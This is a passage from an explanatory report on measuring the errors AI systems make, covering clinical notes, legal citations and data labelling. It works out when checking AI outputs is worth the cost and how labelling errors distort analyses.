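| Wrong dose | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 | 48 |

The missing allergy comes first, although it is the rarest of the three errors. It is also hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. A wrong dose is easier to catch because a pharmacist may question it.

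Critics object that multiplying such scores is arbitrary. The scores are ordinal, so they rank errors but don't measure the distance between them. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. The team could keep all its judgements and number the five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead. The last column shows that the wrong dose would then rank above the misattributed remark. The likelihood scores have the same problem. Misattributed remarks were four times as common as missing allergies in the hospital's sample, but their score is only twice as high.

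The objection is sound, so small differences between products should not decide anything, but the three questions are still worth asking. A team can replace the likelihood score with a measured rate, and plant errors to test how often reviewers notice them. Severity will remain a judgement. hamel.dev argues against graded scales in general, because reviewers disagree about the difference between neighbouring grades and tend to choose the middle. The guide suggests pass-or-fail checks, with separate pass rates for failures that should block a release and those that users can tolerate, so that a missing allergy isn't averaged with misattributed remarks.

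An AI system's mistake can be absurd and still be hard to notice. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report that an AI scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into the Dutch word for "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol into "patient reports no fun". Few readers would miss those errors. But the scribe also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which looks like an ordinary instruction, in the note of a heart patient who had talked about having had cancer.

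### Invented and missing content in clinical notes

Medicine has some of the most detailed evidence on harmful errors, because doctors can grade a note against what happened in the consultation. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations with a family doctor. Two doctors reviewed each note, checking every sentence against the transcript for invented content and the transcript against the note for omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

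| | Invented content | Omitted content |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of these) | 286 (16.7% of these) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that an invented sentence was more likely to be a major error than an omitted one. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one. A doctor who only rereads the note is likely to miss the omissions.

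The percentages would also be higher if measured differently. Doctors counted a missing sentence as an omission only if it was clinically relevant, but the 3.45% omission rate is a share of all sentences in the transcripts, including greetings and small talk. Excluding those would give a higher rate. The 1.47% invention rate is a share of sentences, and the average note had 29 of them, so if the inventions were spread at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one.

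Major inventions were most common in the plan, the part of a note that sets out what should happen next. About 30% of all inventions were negations, statements that something was not the case when the consultation showed that it was. Asgari and colleagues consider negations the most worrying, because a later reader who finds two contradictory statements can't tell which is right.

Knowing the failure modes helped the researchers reduce them. They tried different instructions on sets of 25 notes. In one version, they told the model, among other things, to record every important negative finding and always state whether the patient had drug allergies. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major inventions from 4 to 1. Another change that sounds just as sensible made the notes worse. When the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, major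 omissions rose from 24 to 47 and major inventions from 4 to 25.

The best versions may have done well partly because the researchers compared them on the same transcripts that had guided the changes. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, whose product they were improving. The study also used GPT-4, which is now old. When clinicians wrote notes from transcripts, their notes contained slightly more invented content than the AI's but fewer omissions. An AI note with errors may therefore be no worse than the note it replaces.

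In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied an AI scribe that listened to real visits and drafted the notes. Thirty-one physicians at the University of California, Davis used it in July and August 2024 and graded 356 of the 7,545 drafts. They scored the harm each error could cause if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

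| Kind of error | Notes affected | Notes with severity 4 or 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Invented content | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real remark misplaced or misattributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias against a group of patients | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained at least one serious error. If the graded notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts did. Unlike in the study by Asgari and colleagues, serious inventions slightly outnumbered serious omissions. These physicians judged their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later, so they may have forgotten some of what the drafts left out.

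The grades depended on each physician's judgement. Physicians gave a 3 to a draft that wrongly stated that a patient was on methadone, a 4 to one that wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and a 5 to one that wrongly told a patient to stay on the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Other physicians might well have ranked these errors differently.

Taylor and colleagues also combined the grades into a quality score, which shows a problem with doing arithmetic on ordinal scores. Each of the four kinds of error contributes 1 − 0.2 × severity, so a perfect note scores 4. A note with one error of the highest severity scores 3.0, while a note with three errors of severity 2 scores 2.8 and so ranks as worse. Nineteen notes had a serious error but only 11 notes scored below 3, so a hospital that reviewed only those 11 would miss at least eight of the 19.

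Physicians can remove these errors before signing, and the study measured how much they edited. In the 960 notes with data, they typically changed 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched. Some of the untouched notes may have been perfect. The editing figures don't show how many serious errors remained in the signed notes.

Few studies of AI summaries in medicine assess harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, cites a review of 30 in which only one analysed the risk to patients. It also gives reported hallucination rates ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. Those figures are hard to compare, since a rate per sentence can be many times lower than a rate per note for the same notes.

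### False citations and misread cases

A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist can mislead a court and harm the client. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such incidents. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the total at 129 in mid-2025. By 10 October 2026, the database listed 2,184 incidents, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor.

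Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't provide an error rate because it omits filings whose errors nobody noticed and filings in which AI made no mistakes. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus some in which AI use remained unconfirmed. The seventeenfold rise could come from more lawyers using AI, from judges and opponents checking more carefully, or both.

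To measure an error rate, researchers have to put questions to a system and check every answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and others, who found that specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. These tools look up legal documents before they answer, which should make hallucination less likely. The products have probably changed since, so the figures may not hold for current versions.

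Court decisions are also a biased guide to which errors are most common. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* analysed 342 cases from Charlotin's database and found invented cases or citations in 91% of them. Invented cases are the easiest error to catch, because a search for the citation finds nothing. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a £16 million London dispute in which a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had made up. It also reports that journalists found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools.

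A misread case is harder to notice than an invented one because the case exists and the citation is correct. Only someone who reads the judgment will find that it doesn't support the argument. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, Leiske v. Kidd, in which the defendants complained that a brief contained made-up quotations and legal propositions. The opposing lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the wrong descriptions of the cases.

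In a failure mode and effects analysis, a misread case would score lower than an invented one for known frequency but higher for how hard it is to notice. A program that only checks that every cited case exists would pass the corrected Delaware brief, so a firm's own error analysis should include reading a sample of the cited judgments.

### Sourcing in intelligence reports

In intelligence analysis, a statement can be an error even if it is true. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the US government's standards for analysts, requires them to describe how reliable their sources are, express uncertainty properly, and distinguish what the sources reported from the analysts' own assumptions and judgements.

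Suppose a report reads, "One source with indirect access said the factory had closed," and an AI summary reads, "The factory has closed." The summary may turn out to be correct, but it leaves out the reader's reason for doubt. A reviewer who counted only false statements would miss this error, so it needs its own category. Its rate would be the share of qualified source statements that lose their qualification in the summary. Agencies publish little about how often their AI tools make such mistakes.

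### How much of this can a model do?

Reading outputs takes experts' time, so developers would like models to find and sort the errors. In August 2026, Zhang and Beheshti tested how well models find errors (*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*). They gave 15 models clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese and asked whether each note contained a medical error. The notes came in pairs that differed in only one passage, usually a single sentence. In one pair, the faulty note names the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection. The models saw each note separately.

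A model gets a pair right only if it flags the faulty note and passes the correct one. Tossing a coin for each note would get 25% of pairs right, and 13 of the 15 models did worse. The table shows averages for five of them.

| Model | Faulty notes flagged | Correct notes passed | Both notes in a pair right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% |
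| Llama 3.1-70B | 63.6% | 51.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85.2% | 21.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% |

The scores in the last column are low mostly because the models gave both notes the same verdict, not because they confused good notes with bad ones. Giving the same verdict is natural when two notes are almost identical, but random guessing has no such tendency. Gemma 3-4B flagged nearly everything. If 50 of every 1,000 notes were faulty, a model with its rates would flag about 47 of them and about 882 of the 950 good ones, so a doctor would save hardly any reading.

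The usual summary score, F1, rewards this behaviour. A program that flags every note in a balanced set scores 0.67, although it can't tell the two notes in any pair apart. On one English test set, the three models with the highest F1 scores got the fewest pairs right.

The models were better at finding the important sentence than at judging it. Zhang and Beheshti asked them to cite evidence, and looked at pairs from the same test set in which a model had marked both notes as wrong. On average, the models cited the actual error in the faulty note in 70% of these pairs. In 38%, they also cited the matching, correct sentence in the other note. They may have cited the diagnosis because it is the most prominent part of a note, whether or not it is wrong. Even so, a doctor could use the cited sentence to decide where to start reading.

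These models all had at most 70 billion parameters, and hospitals can run them on their own computers. The researchers also tried GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model from 2025, on one test set. It got 42.3% of pairs right, compared with 24.3% for the best of the others. Current leading models may do much better. The test contained no omissions, which were the most common error in both studies of AI-written notes. The models also had no transcript to compare the notes with.

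*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models identify what is wrong with outputs already known to be faulty. The researchers described the errors in 297 such outputs from 12 datasets, including translations, maths problems and answers to medical questions. They then gave models the task, the faulty output and a reference answer, and asked for the most important problem. GPT-4o agreed with the human explanation in 66.3% of cases, the best model in 68.7% and a very small model in 30.7%.

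Even two-thirds may overstate how well the models of that time explained errors. They were told that each output was faulty, and the researchers had left out outputs with several problems or a doubtful reference answer. Another model judged whether the explanations matched, and in a separate check such models agreed with a person 85–90% of the time. All the models are now old, so newer ones probably explain more errors correctly. But if a model misdescribes even a tenth of failures, the count for a rare failure mode can be badly wrong, because its few cases may all be misfiled.

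Models can also hide a problem when they group errors too broadly. hamel.dev gives the example of a model that labels both "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as login issues, though the first is a stability problem and the second a speed problem. In a hospital, a heading such as "incomplete medication history" could cover both an unrecorded vitamin and an unrecorded allergy.

The guide therefore recommends that a person read at least the first 30 outputs without suggestions from a model, so that the model's guesses don't influence what they notice. Then a model can search the rest for similar failures and propose ways to group them, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion.

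Once the failure modes are clear, a model can check new outputs for each one. The guide suggests a separate grader for each failure mode that needs judgement, and 100 to 200 outputs that an expert has labelled as passing or failing. Some of these should be kept for a final test, which measures how many real failures the grader catches and how many good outputs it passes. Gemma 3-4B would do very well at catching failures but would wrongly fail too many good outputs.

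## When is an imperfect output still worth using?

An organisation that knows which mistakes an AI system makes, and how often, still has to decide whether to use it. The alternative is usually to do the task by hand. With AI, somebody has to write the request, check the output and fix it if it is wrong. Some errors will get past the check, and somebody will have to deal with the consequences later.

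### The break-even error rate

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and prompting and checking an AI system takes 15. The check catches 80% of wrong outputs, and the person then redoes the task by hand, which takes another 60 minutes. Assume for now that work by hand is free of error. If q is the share of outputs that are wrong and L is the cost of a missed error in minutes, then

expected cost with AI = 15 + q × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × L)

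This is less than 60 minutes when

q < 45 / (48 + 0.2 × L)

AI is worth using up to an error rate of about 27% if a missed error does harm equivalent to losing 600 minutes, but only up to about 3.6% if the harm is equivalent to losing 6,000 minutes.

The quality of the check also matters a great deal. The table shows the highest error rate at which AI is still worth using, assuming that checking always takes the same amount of time.

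| Share of errors caught | Missed error costs 600 minutes | Missed error costs 6,000 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 27% | 3.6% |
| 95% | 52% | 13% |
| 99% | 69% | 38% |
| 100% | 75% | 75% |

If a check catches every error, the harm a missed error would do no longer matters. An AI system can then save time even if most of its outputs are wrong.

Assuming that people make no mistakes favours work by hand. If they got 2% of tasks wrong, including the ones they redid, the limits for a check that catches 80% of errors would rise from 27% to 32% and from 3.6% to 12%. The second limit rises so much because even a 2% error rate adds a lot of time when each error adds 6,000 minutes.

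Often nobody knows the cost of a missed error, though an organisation needs at least an estimate to set a formal error limit. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests starting from measured results and working out how expensive an error would have to be before AI stopped paying:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task / extra errors per task

A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks is worth using if each extra error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to fix. Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and others, who chose a business problem they expected GPT-4 to handle badly and gave it to consultants. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. Using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if fixing a wrong answer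 took less than about 49 minutes, which seems unlikely for advice that a client has already acted on.

### When is a check worth making?

Suppose that 5 of the 15 minutes go on prompting and 10 on checking. Skipping the check saves 10 minutes but lets every error through. The check is worth making when

q × 0.8 × (L − 60) > 10

In general, a check is worthwhile if the probability of an error, times the chance of catching it, times the loss avoided, exceeds the cost of the check. The loss avoided is L − 60 because a person who catches the error still has to redo the task.

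| Cost of a missed error | Use without checking | Use and check | Work by hand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 minutes | Error rate below 2.3% | 2.3% to 27% | Above 27% |
| 6,000 minutes | Error rate below 0.2% | 0.2% to 3.6% | Above 3.6% |

A check has no value if its result can't change what anyone does. An editor who is going to delete a paragraph has no reason to verify its figures. Chu and Huang (2026) found in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* that AI models often buy such checks. In simulated projects, seven models could pay to test a partner's work. In one project, a test cost 0.30 units and lowered the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the models bought it. Across one group of projects, the models bought 108 tests that weren't worth their price, and 61 of those would have been useless even if free.

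People can also choose how long to check. In Lijo's model, workers find fewer errors with each extra minute, and a sensible worker stops when another minute is likely to save less than a minute of later work. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if missed. Checking then saves time only if the AI is wrong more than 5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85% of the time. A worker would need to check about 350 drafts and find no errors to be reasonably confident that the AI's error rate is below that.

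When the AI's error rate is above 0.85%, the best amount of checking in the model always leaves errors in 0.85% of the finished work. Replacing an AI that is wrong 20% of the time with one that is wrong 5% of the time would save about seven minutes of checking per task but leave just as many errors in the finished work. To reduce those errors, an organisation has to make checking easier or treat errors as more costly. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, and it fails under some other assumptions.

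Misjudging the error rate wastes time, especially when people underestimate it. If people in this example think errors are ten times rarer than they are, they save about 12 minutes of working time but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. If they think errors are ten times more common than they are, they lose only about 7 minutes to needless checking.

Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up nine figures in short financial briefs. A wrong figure actually appeared in 30% of the briefs. When the reviewer knew this, it missed none. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer look-ups per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of all briefs. Based on the times assigned in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of damage. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave,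 but many organisations now use one AI to check another.

### How a sensible choice can harm the employer

The person who decides whether to check an AI output often doesn't bear the consequences of a missed error. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who chooses the probability of giving a task to AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. If the worker notices an error, they redo the task by hand.

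success = (1 − d)w + da + d(1 − a)φ(s)w

cost = (1 − d)H + d[A + V(s) + (1 − a)φ(s)H]

Here w is the chance that the worker gets the task right, a is the chance that the AI does, and φ(s) is the chance of noticing an AI error. H is the cost of doing the task by hand, A is the cost of running the AI, and V(s) is the cost of checking. The three parts of the first formula are the three ways to succeed: the worker does the task correctly, the AI does, or the worker catches an AI error and then gets the task right.

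In the researchers' main illustration, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and running the AI costs nothing. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, with the cost of the effort subtracted in either case. The employer gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, and bears 30% of the worker's cost. If the task takes 2 units of effort by hand, the formulas give these results.

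| Way of working | Success | Cost | Value to worker | Value to employer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| By hand | 75% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| AI, unchecked | 65% | 0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, with a check that catches 59% of errors | 80% | 1.1 | 4.1 | 8.6 |

A worker who is good at catching the AI's errors should use it and check its output, which also benefits the employer. For a worker who would catch only a sixth of the errors even with full effort, checking isn't worth the effort, but using the AI unchecked is still better than working by hand (3.1 versus 2.5). The employer's value then falls from 6.9 to 4.9. This happens even though the worker has made no mistake and knows exactly how unreliable the AI is, because a failure harms the employer much more than the worker.

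Small differences between workers can lead to very different choices. For any given amount of checking, the worker's value changes linearly with d, the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate either everything or nothing. In this illustration, a poor checker should work by hand if that takes less than 1.4 units of effort and delegate every task if it takes more. Two workers who need 1.39 and 1.41 units are almost identical, but one succeeds 75% of the time and the other 65%. A fast worker who becomes slightly better at checking may likewise jump from manual work to delegating everything and checking it thoroughly. Among people who already delegate, checking can increase gradually from zero. The jumps also become smoother if delegation gets steadily harder as its share of the work grows.

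Better AI can make the employer's problem worse. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the threshold drops from 1.4 units to 0.7. More people who check poorly then stop working by hand, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding people for checking helps, as long as the employer can see whether they have checked.

They also apply the model to a clinician who diagnosed 38 patients with and without AI. With AI, the average time fell from 172.5 to 116.8 seconds, but the share of fully correct diagnoses fell from 44.7% to 39.5%. The AI alone got 36.8% fully correct, so the clinician caught few of its errors. Lijo calculates that AI was worth using here only if avoiding an extra wrong diagnosis was worth less than about 18 minutes of the clinician's time. However, the drop in accuracy was only two patients, which could easily be chance.

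### Errors that are cheap to find and errors that aren't

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, sort work by what it costs to automate and what it costs to verify. They point out that in early uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, people could judge the output in seconds. How hard it is to undo an error matters just as much.

A draft letter takes little effort to check and fix, because the writer was going to read it anyway and can correct a clumsy sentence in a moment. Wrong labels in a large dataset may do little harm if the errors are random and mostly cancel out in the totals.

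Checking whether a single paper suggested by an AI exists is quick, but checking many takes time. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate student workers for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, and 22 had given up AI for some tasks because it was too much trouble. One stopped using it to find research papers because sifting out the invented ones took as long as an ordinary search. Another spent two hours prompting a model for help with a data problem, then learned the operation from documentation and videos in thirty minutes. Checking the suggested papers also doesn't reveal the good ones that the model left out.

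Code with automated tests is better still, because the tests run in seconds and a programmer can usually reverse a bad change. But tests find only the faults they cover, and the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Long tasks need repeated checks even when each step is reliable. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Keeping the chance of an error between checks below 20% would require a check about every 22 steps.

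Machine-checked proofs are the extreme case. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No mathematician could have read it all, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed the result. People don't have to trust Alpöge or Claude, but they still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same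 as the original conjecture, which is a far smaller job than reading the proof.

At the other extreme, nobody can check the advice before acting on it, as in an emergency, so the catch rate is zero. In the opening example, with 5 minutes of prompting and no checking, using AI would save time on average only up to an error rate of 9% if each error lost 600 minutes, or 0.9% if it lost 6,000. If the person also has no time to do the task properly by hand, the fair comparison is with their own best guess, which may be worse than the AI's answer.

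Some errors are easy to catch but cannot be undone once someone acts on them. A model told one of the students in Viana's study to sterilise live frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. The student recognised the mistake, but a beginner might have followed the advice, and checking it afterwards would have been too late.

Catalini and colleagues expect more and more work to be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They argue that firms will have good reason to use unchecked outputs anyway, because other people bear some of the damage. Firms then have the same conflict with the public that workers have with their employers.

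### Time saved after checking

Headline speeds usually leave out the checking. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, compared OpenAI's models with professionals on 220 work tasks that took an expert 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 was 90 times faster, at about 4.5 minutes. But reviewing an output took 109 minutes, and graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's in only 39% of cases. If the expert redoes the rest from scratch, then

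4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

So GPT-5 makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. The older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, would have slowed the expert down.

That calculation understates GPT-5's usefulness, because an output can be worse than an expert's and still be usable. When other experts rated the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to an expert's, they called only about 29% bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only those outputs, the work would go a little over twice as fast. Newer models should do better, but even a perfect and instant one could not make the expert more than 3.7 times as fast if every review still took 109 minutes. None of these figures accounts for the consequences of errors that the reviewer missed.

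Trials with real work have found smaller and less certain gains, and one found a loss. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or banned AI on tasks that developers had chosen from their own projects. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Lijo re-analysed the data, which cover 246 tasks by 16 developers, using a method suited to such a small group. The plausible range for the slowdown just included zero, but was still far from the speed-up the developers thought they had experienced.

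A later experiment, begun in August 2025, suggests that AI saved developers time. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both uncertainty ranges include zero. The true savings are probably larger, since 30–50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, so they seem to have had some idea of where it would help.

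Self-reports are much more favorable. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the earlier developers had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

A company can also appear to save time by moving the work of checking to someone else. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. Ten months later, the number of code changes per developer and the number each reviewer had to handle had both nearly doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not have to reverse or repair changes more often than before, although it could do so only for faults that somebody noticed. It had unlimited access to AI tools,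 so its gains may be larger than most firms can expect.

AI can be worth using even when it makes the work slower. Lijo cites a 2025 trial by Goh and others in which physicians using AI took about two minutes longer per case but scored 6.5 points higher on their reasoning, a gain that justifies the extra time when the illness is serious.

### Do people still find errors when errors are rare?

The break-even calculation treats the share of errors caught as fixed, but people are worse at finding rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed a study in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, a higher share than when cancerous cells were common. Taking a majority vote of seven students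 made this worse, because if most students miss a cell, most of any group of seven will usually miss it too.

If the same thing happens with AI outputs, a low error rate can be misleading. Suppose an AI is wrong 3% of the time and each missed error wastes 6,000 minutes. If checking catches 80% of errors, the expected time per task is 52 minutes, less than the 60 minutes it takes by hand. If checking catches 49%, the expected time is 108 minutes. Looking for cells is not the same as reading a report, so the 49% is only an illustration, but it shows how much the result depends on the share of errors caught, which few organisations measure.

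Checking less can be reasonable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, users said that repeated success had made further checks seem less worthwhile, and that they looked harder when more was at stake. That is roughly what the rule for checking recommends. The danger is that people keep checking, and others rely on their checks, but the checks no longer catch much. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a court filing that included non-existent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court caught them, and the court relied on them in an order that a higher court later threw out.

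One remedy is to make errors seem more common. Epping and colleagues tried this with 290 people on an app for labelling medical images, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. They mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they had got those right. When half of the known images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. An employer could do something similar by planting known errors among AI outputs, though staff would then waste some time on outputs that were fine.

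Another option is to correct people's answers afterwards. Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and the researchers used the images with known answers to adjust for the tendency to guess too low. When they combined nine people's adjusted answers and adjusted the result again, the final answers missed about 9% of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of the others. Nine combined yes-or-no answers missed about 28% of cancerous cells. This works for simple labels that several people can judge, but would be hard to apply to a long report.

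A second checker can also help. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of hazards. But if the AI catches only hazards that the person would have caught anyway, they still miss 20%. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checking another AI is likely to share its blind spots, and the students' votes show that people can share them too. Planting errors and counting how many get past both checkers would show whether the second one is worth having. In the opening example, where a missed error leads to 6,000 minutes of lost time, cutting missed errors from 20% to 8% would raise the highest worthwhile error rate from 3.6% to 8.4%, as long as the second check took no extra time.

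## How do errors in AI-labelled data change the result of an analysis?

Researchers who use AI to label thousands of documents usually want a total or a comparison between groups, not the individual labels. In the archive of 10,000 documents, the model's mistakes don't cancel out, because it wrongly marks more documents as relevant than it misses. A researcher who assumed that they did would put the relevant share at 13.5% when it is actually 10%, even though 94.5% of the labels are right.

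### Recovering the true share

The documents a model marks are the relevant ones it finds plus the irrelevant ones it marks by mistake. If p is the true share of relevant documents, then

observed share = recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

= 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.135

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

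p = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

= (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 0.10

With these error rates, the model's own count would be right only if a third of the documents were relevant. It overcounts when relevant documents are rarer than that and undercounts when they are more common.

The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. Suppose a tester estimated the 95% specificity from 200 irrelevant documents, which gives a margin of about three percentage points either way. At a specificity of 92% the corrected share would be 6.7%, and at 98% it would be 13.1%. The error rates also have to come from documents like those in the archive, since a model may make more mistakes on handwritten letters than on typed reports.

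### Comparing two groups

Suppose 20% of one department's documents are relevant and 10% of another's, and the model has the same recall and specificity for both. It marks 22% of the first department's documents and 13.5% of the second's, so a true difference of 10 points looks like 8.5. When error rates are equal, wrong marks raise both shares in the same way, and

observed difference = (recall + specificity − 1) × true difference

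When the model's error rates are the same in the groups being compared, its errors make a real difference between them look smaller, here multiplying it by 0.85. On average, the errors can't create a difference, or reverse one if the model is better than chance. Dividing the measured difference by 0.85 restores the true difference.

Error rates that differ between groups are more dangerous. Suppose 10% of the documents are relevant in both departments and the model finds 90% of them, but it wrongly marks 5% of irrelevant documents in one department and 10% in the other, perhaps because the second uses similar vocabulary in its routine letters. The model then marks 13.5% of documents as relevant in the first department and 18% in the second, a difference of 4.5 points where none exists. Labelling more documents only makes this difference look more certain. With 5,000 documents from each department,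 it would be about six times its standard error.

Correcting both departments with the same average error rate would widen the false gap between them from 4.5 to 5.5 points (4.5 / 0.825). The researcher would have to use separate error rates for each department to bring both shares back to 10%.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated how much labelling errors can change a result. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether a new antibiotic causes more bad reactions than an older drug, and an AI labeller reads 10,000 patient records to find the reactions. The true effect, measured in log-odds, is 1.0.

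| The labeller's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gets a random 15% of labels wrong | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% to the old one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% to the old one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller gives the best estimate of the three. The other two have almost the same accuracy, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous.

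### How the word "you" created a trend

Such errors can come from something the researcher didn't think to check. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million comments on news articles as toxic or not, and compared its labels with the majority votes of human raters. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each further level of replies according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the human labels.

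Haiku tended to wrongly label comments as toxic when they addressed someone directly. For example, it labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the human raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar word and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% respectively. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku wrongly flagged more of them.

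To test the cause, Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person throughout a sample of about 60,000 comments. This removed two-thirds of the distortion in the trend. But when they told Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, the distortion grew, and it grew more when they let the model reason for longer.

Agreement with human labels did not reveal the problem either. Yue and Vance had Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 and set the cut-off so that it flagged about as many as the human raters did. Haiku then agreed with the raters better than Google's smaller Gemma 3 27B did. But toxicity still rose with depth in Haiku's ratings, while it fell in both Gemma's ratings and the human labels. Correcting Haiku's original labels with overall error rates made the false trend steeper, from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. The average correction had the same kind of effect in the comparison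 of the two departments.

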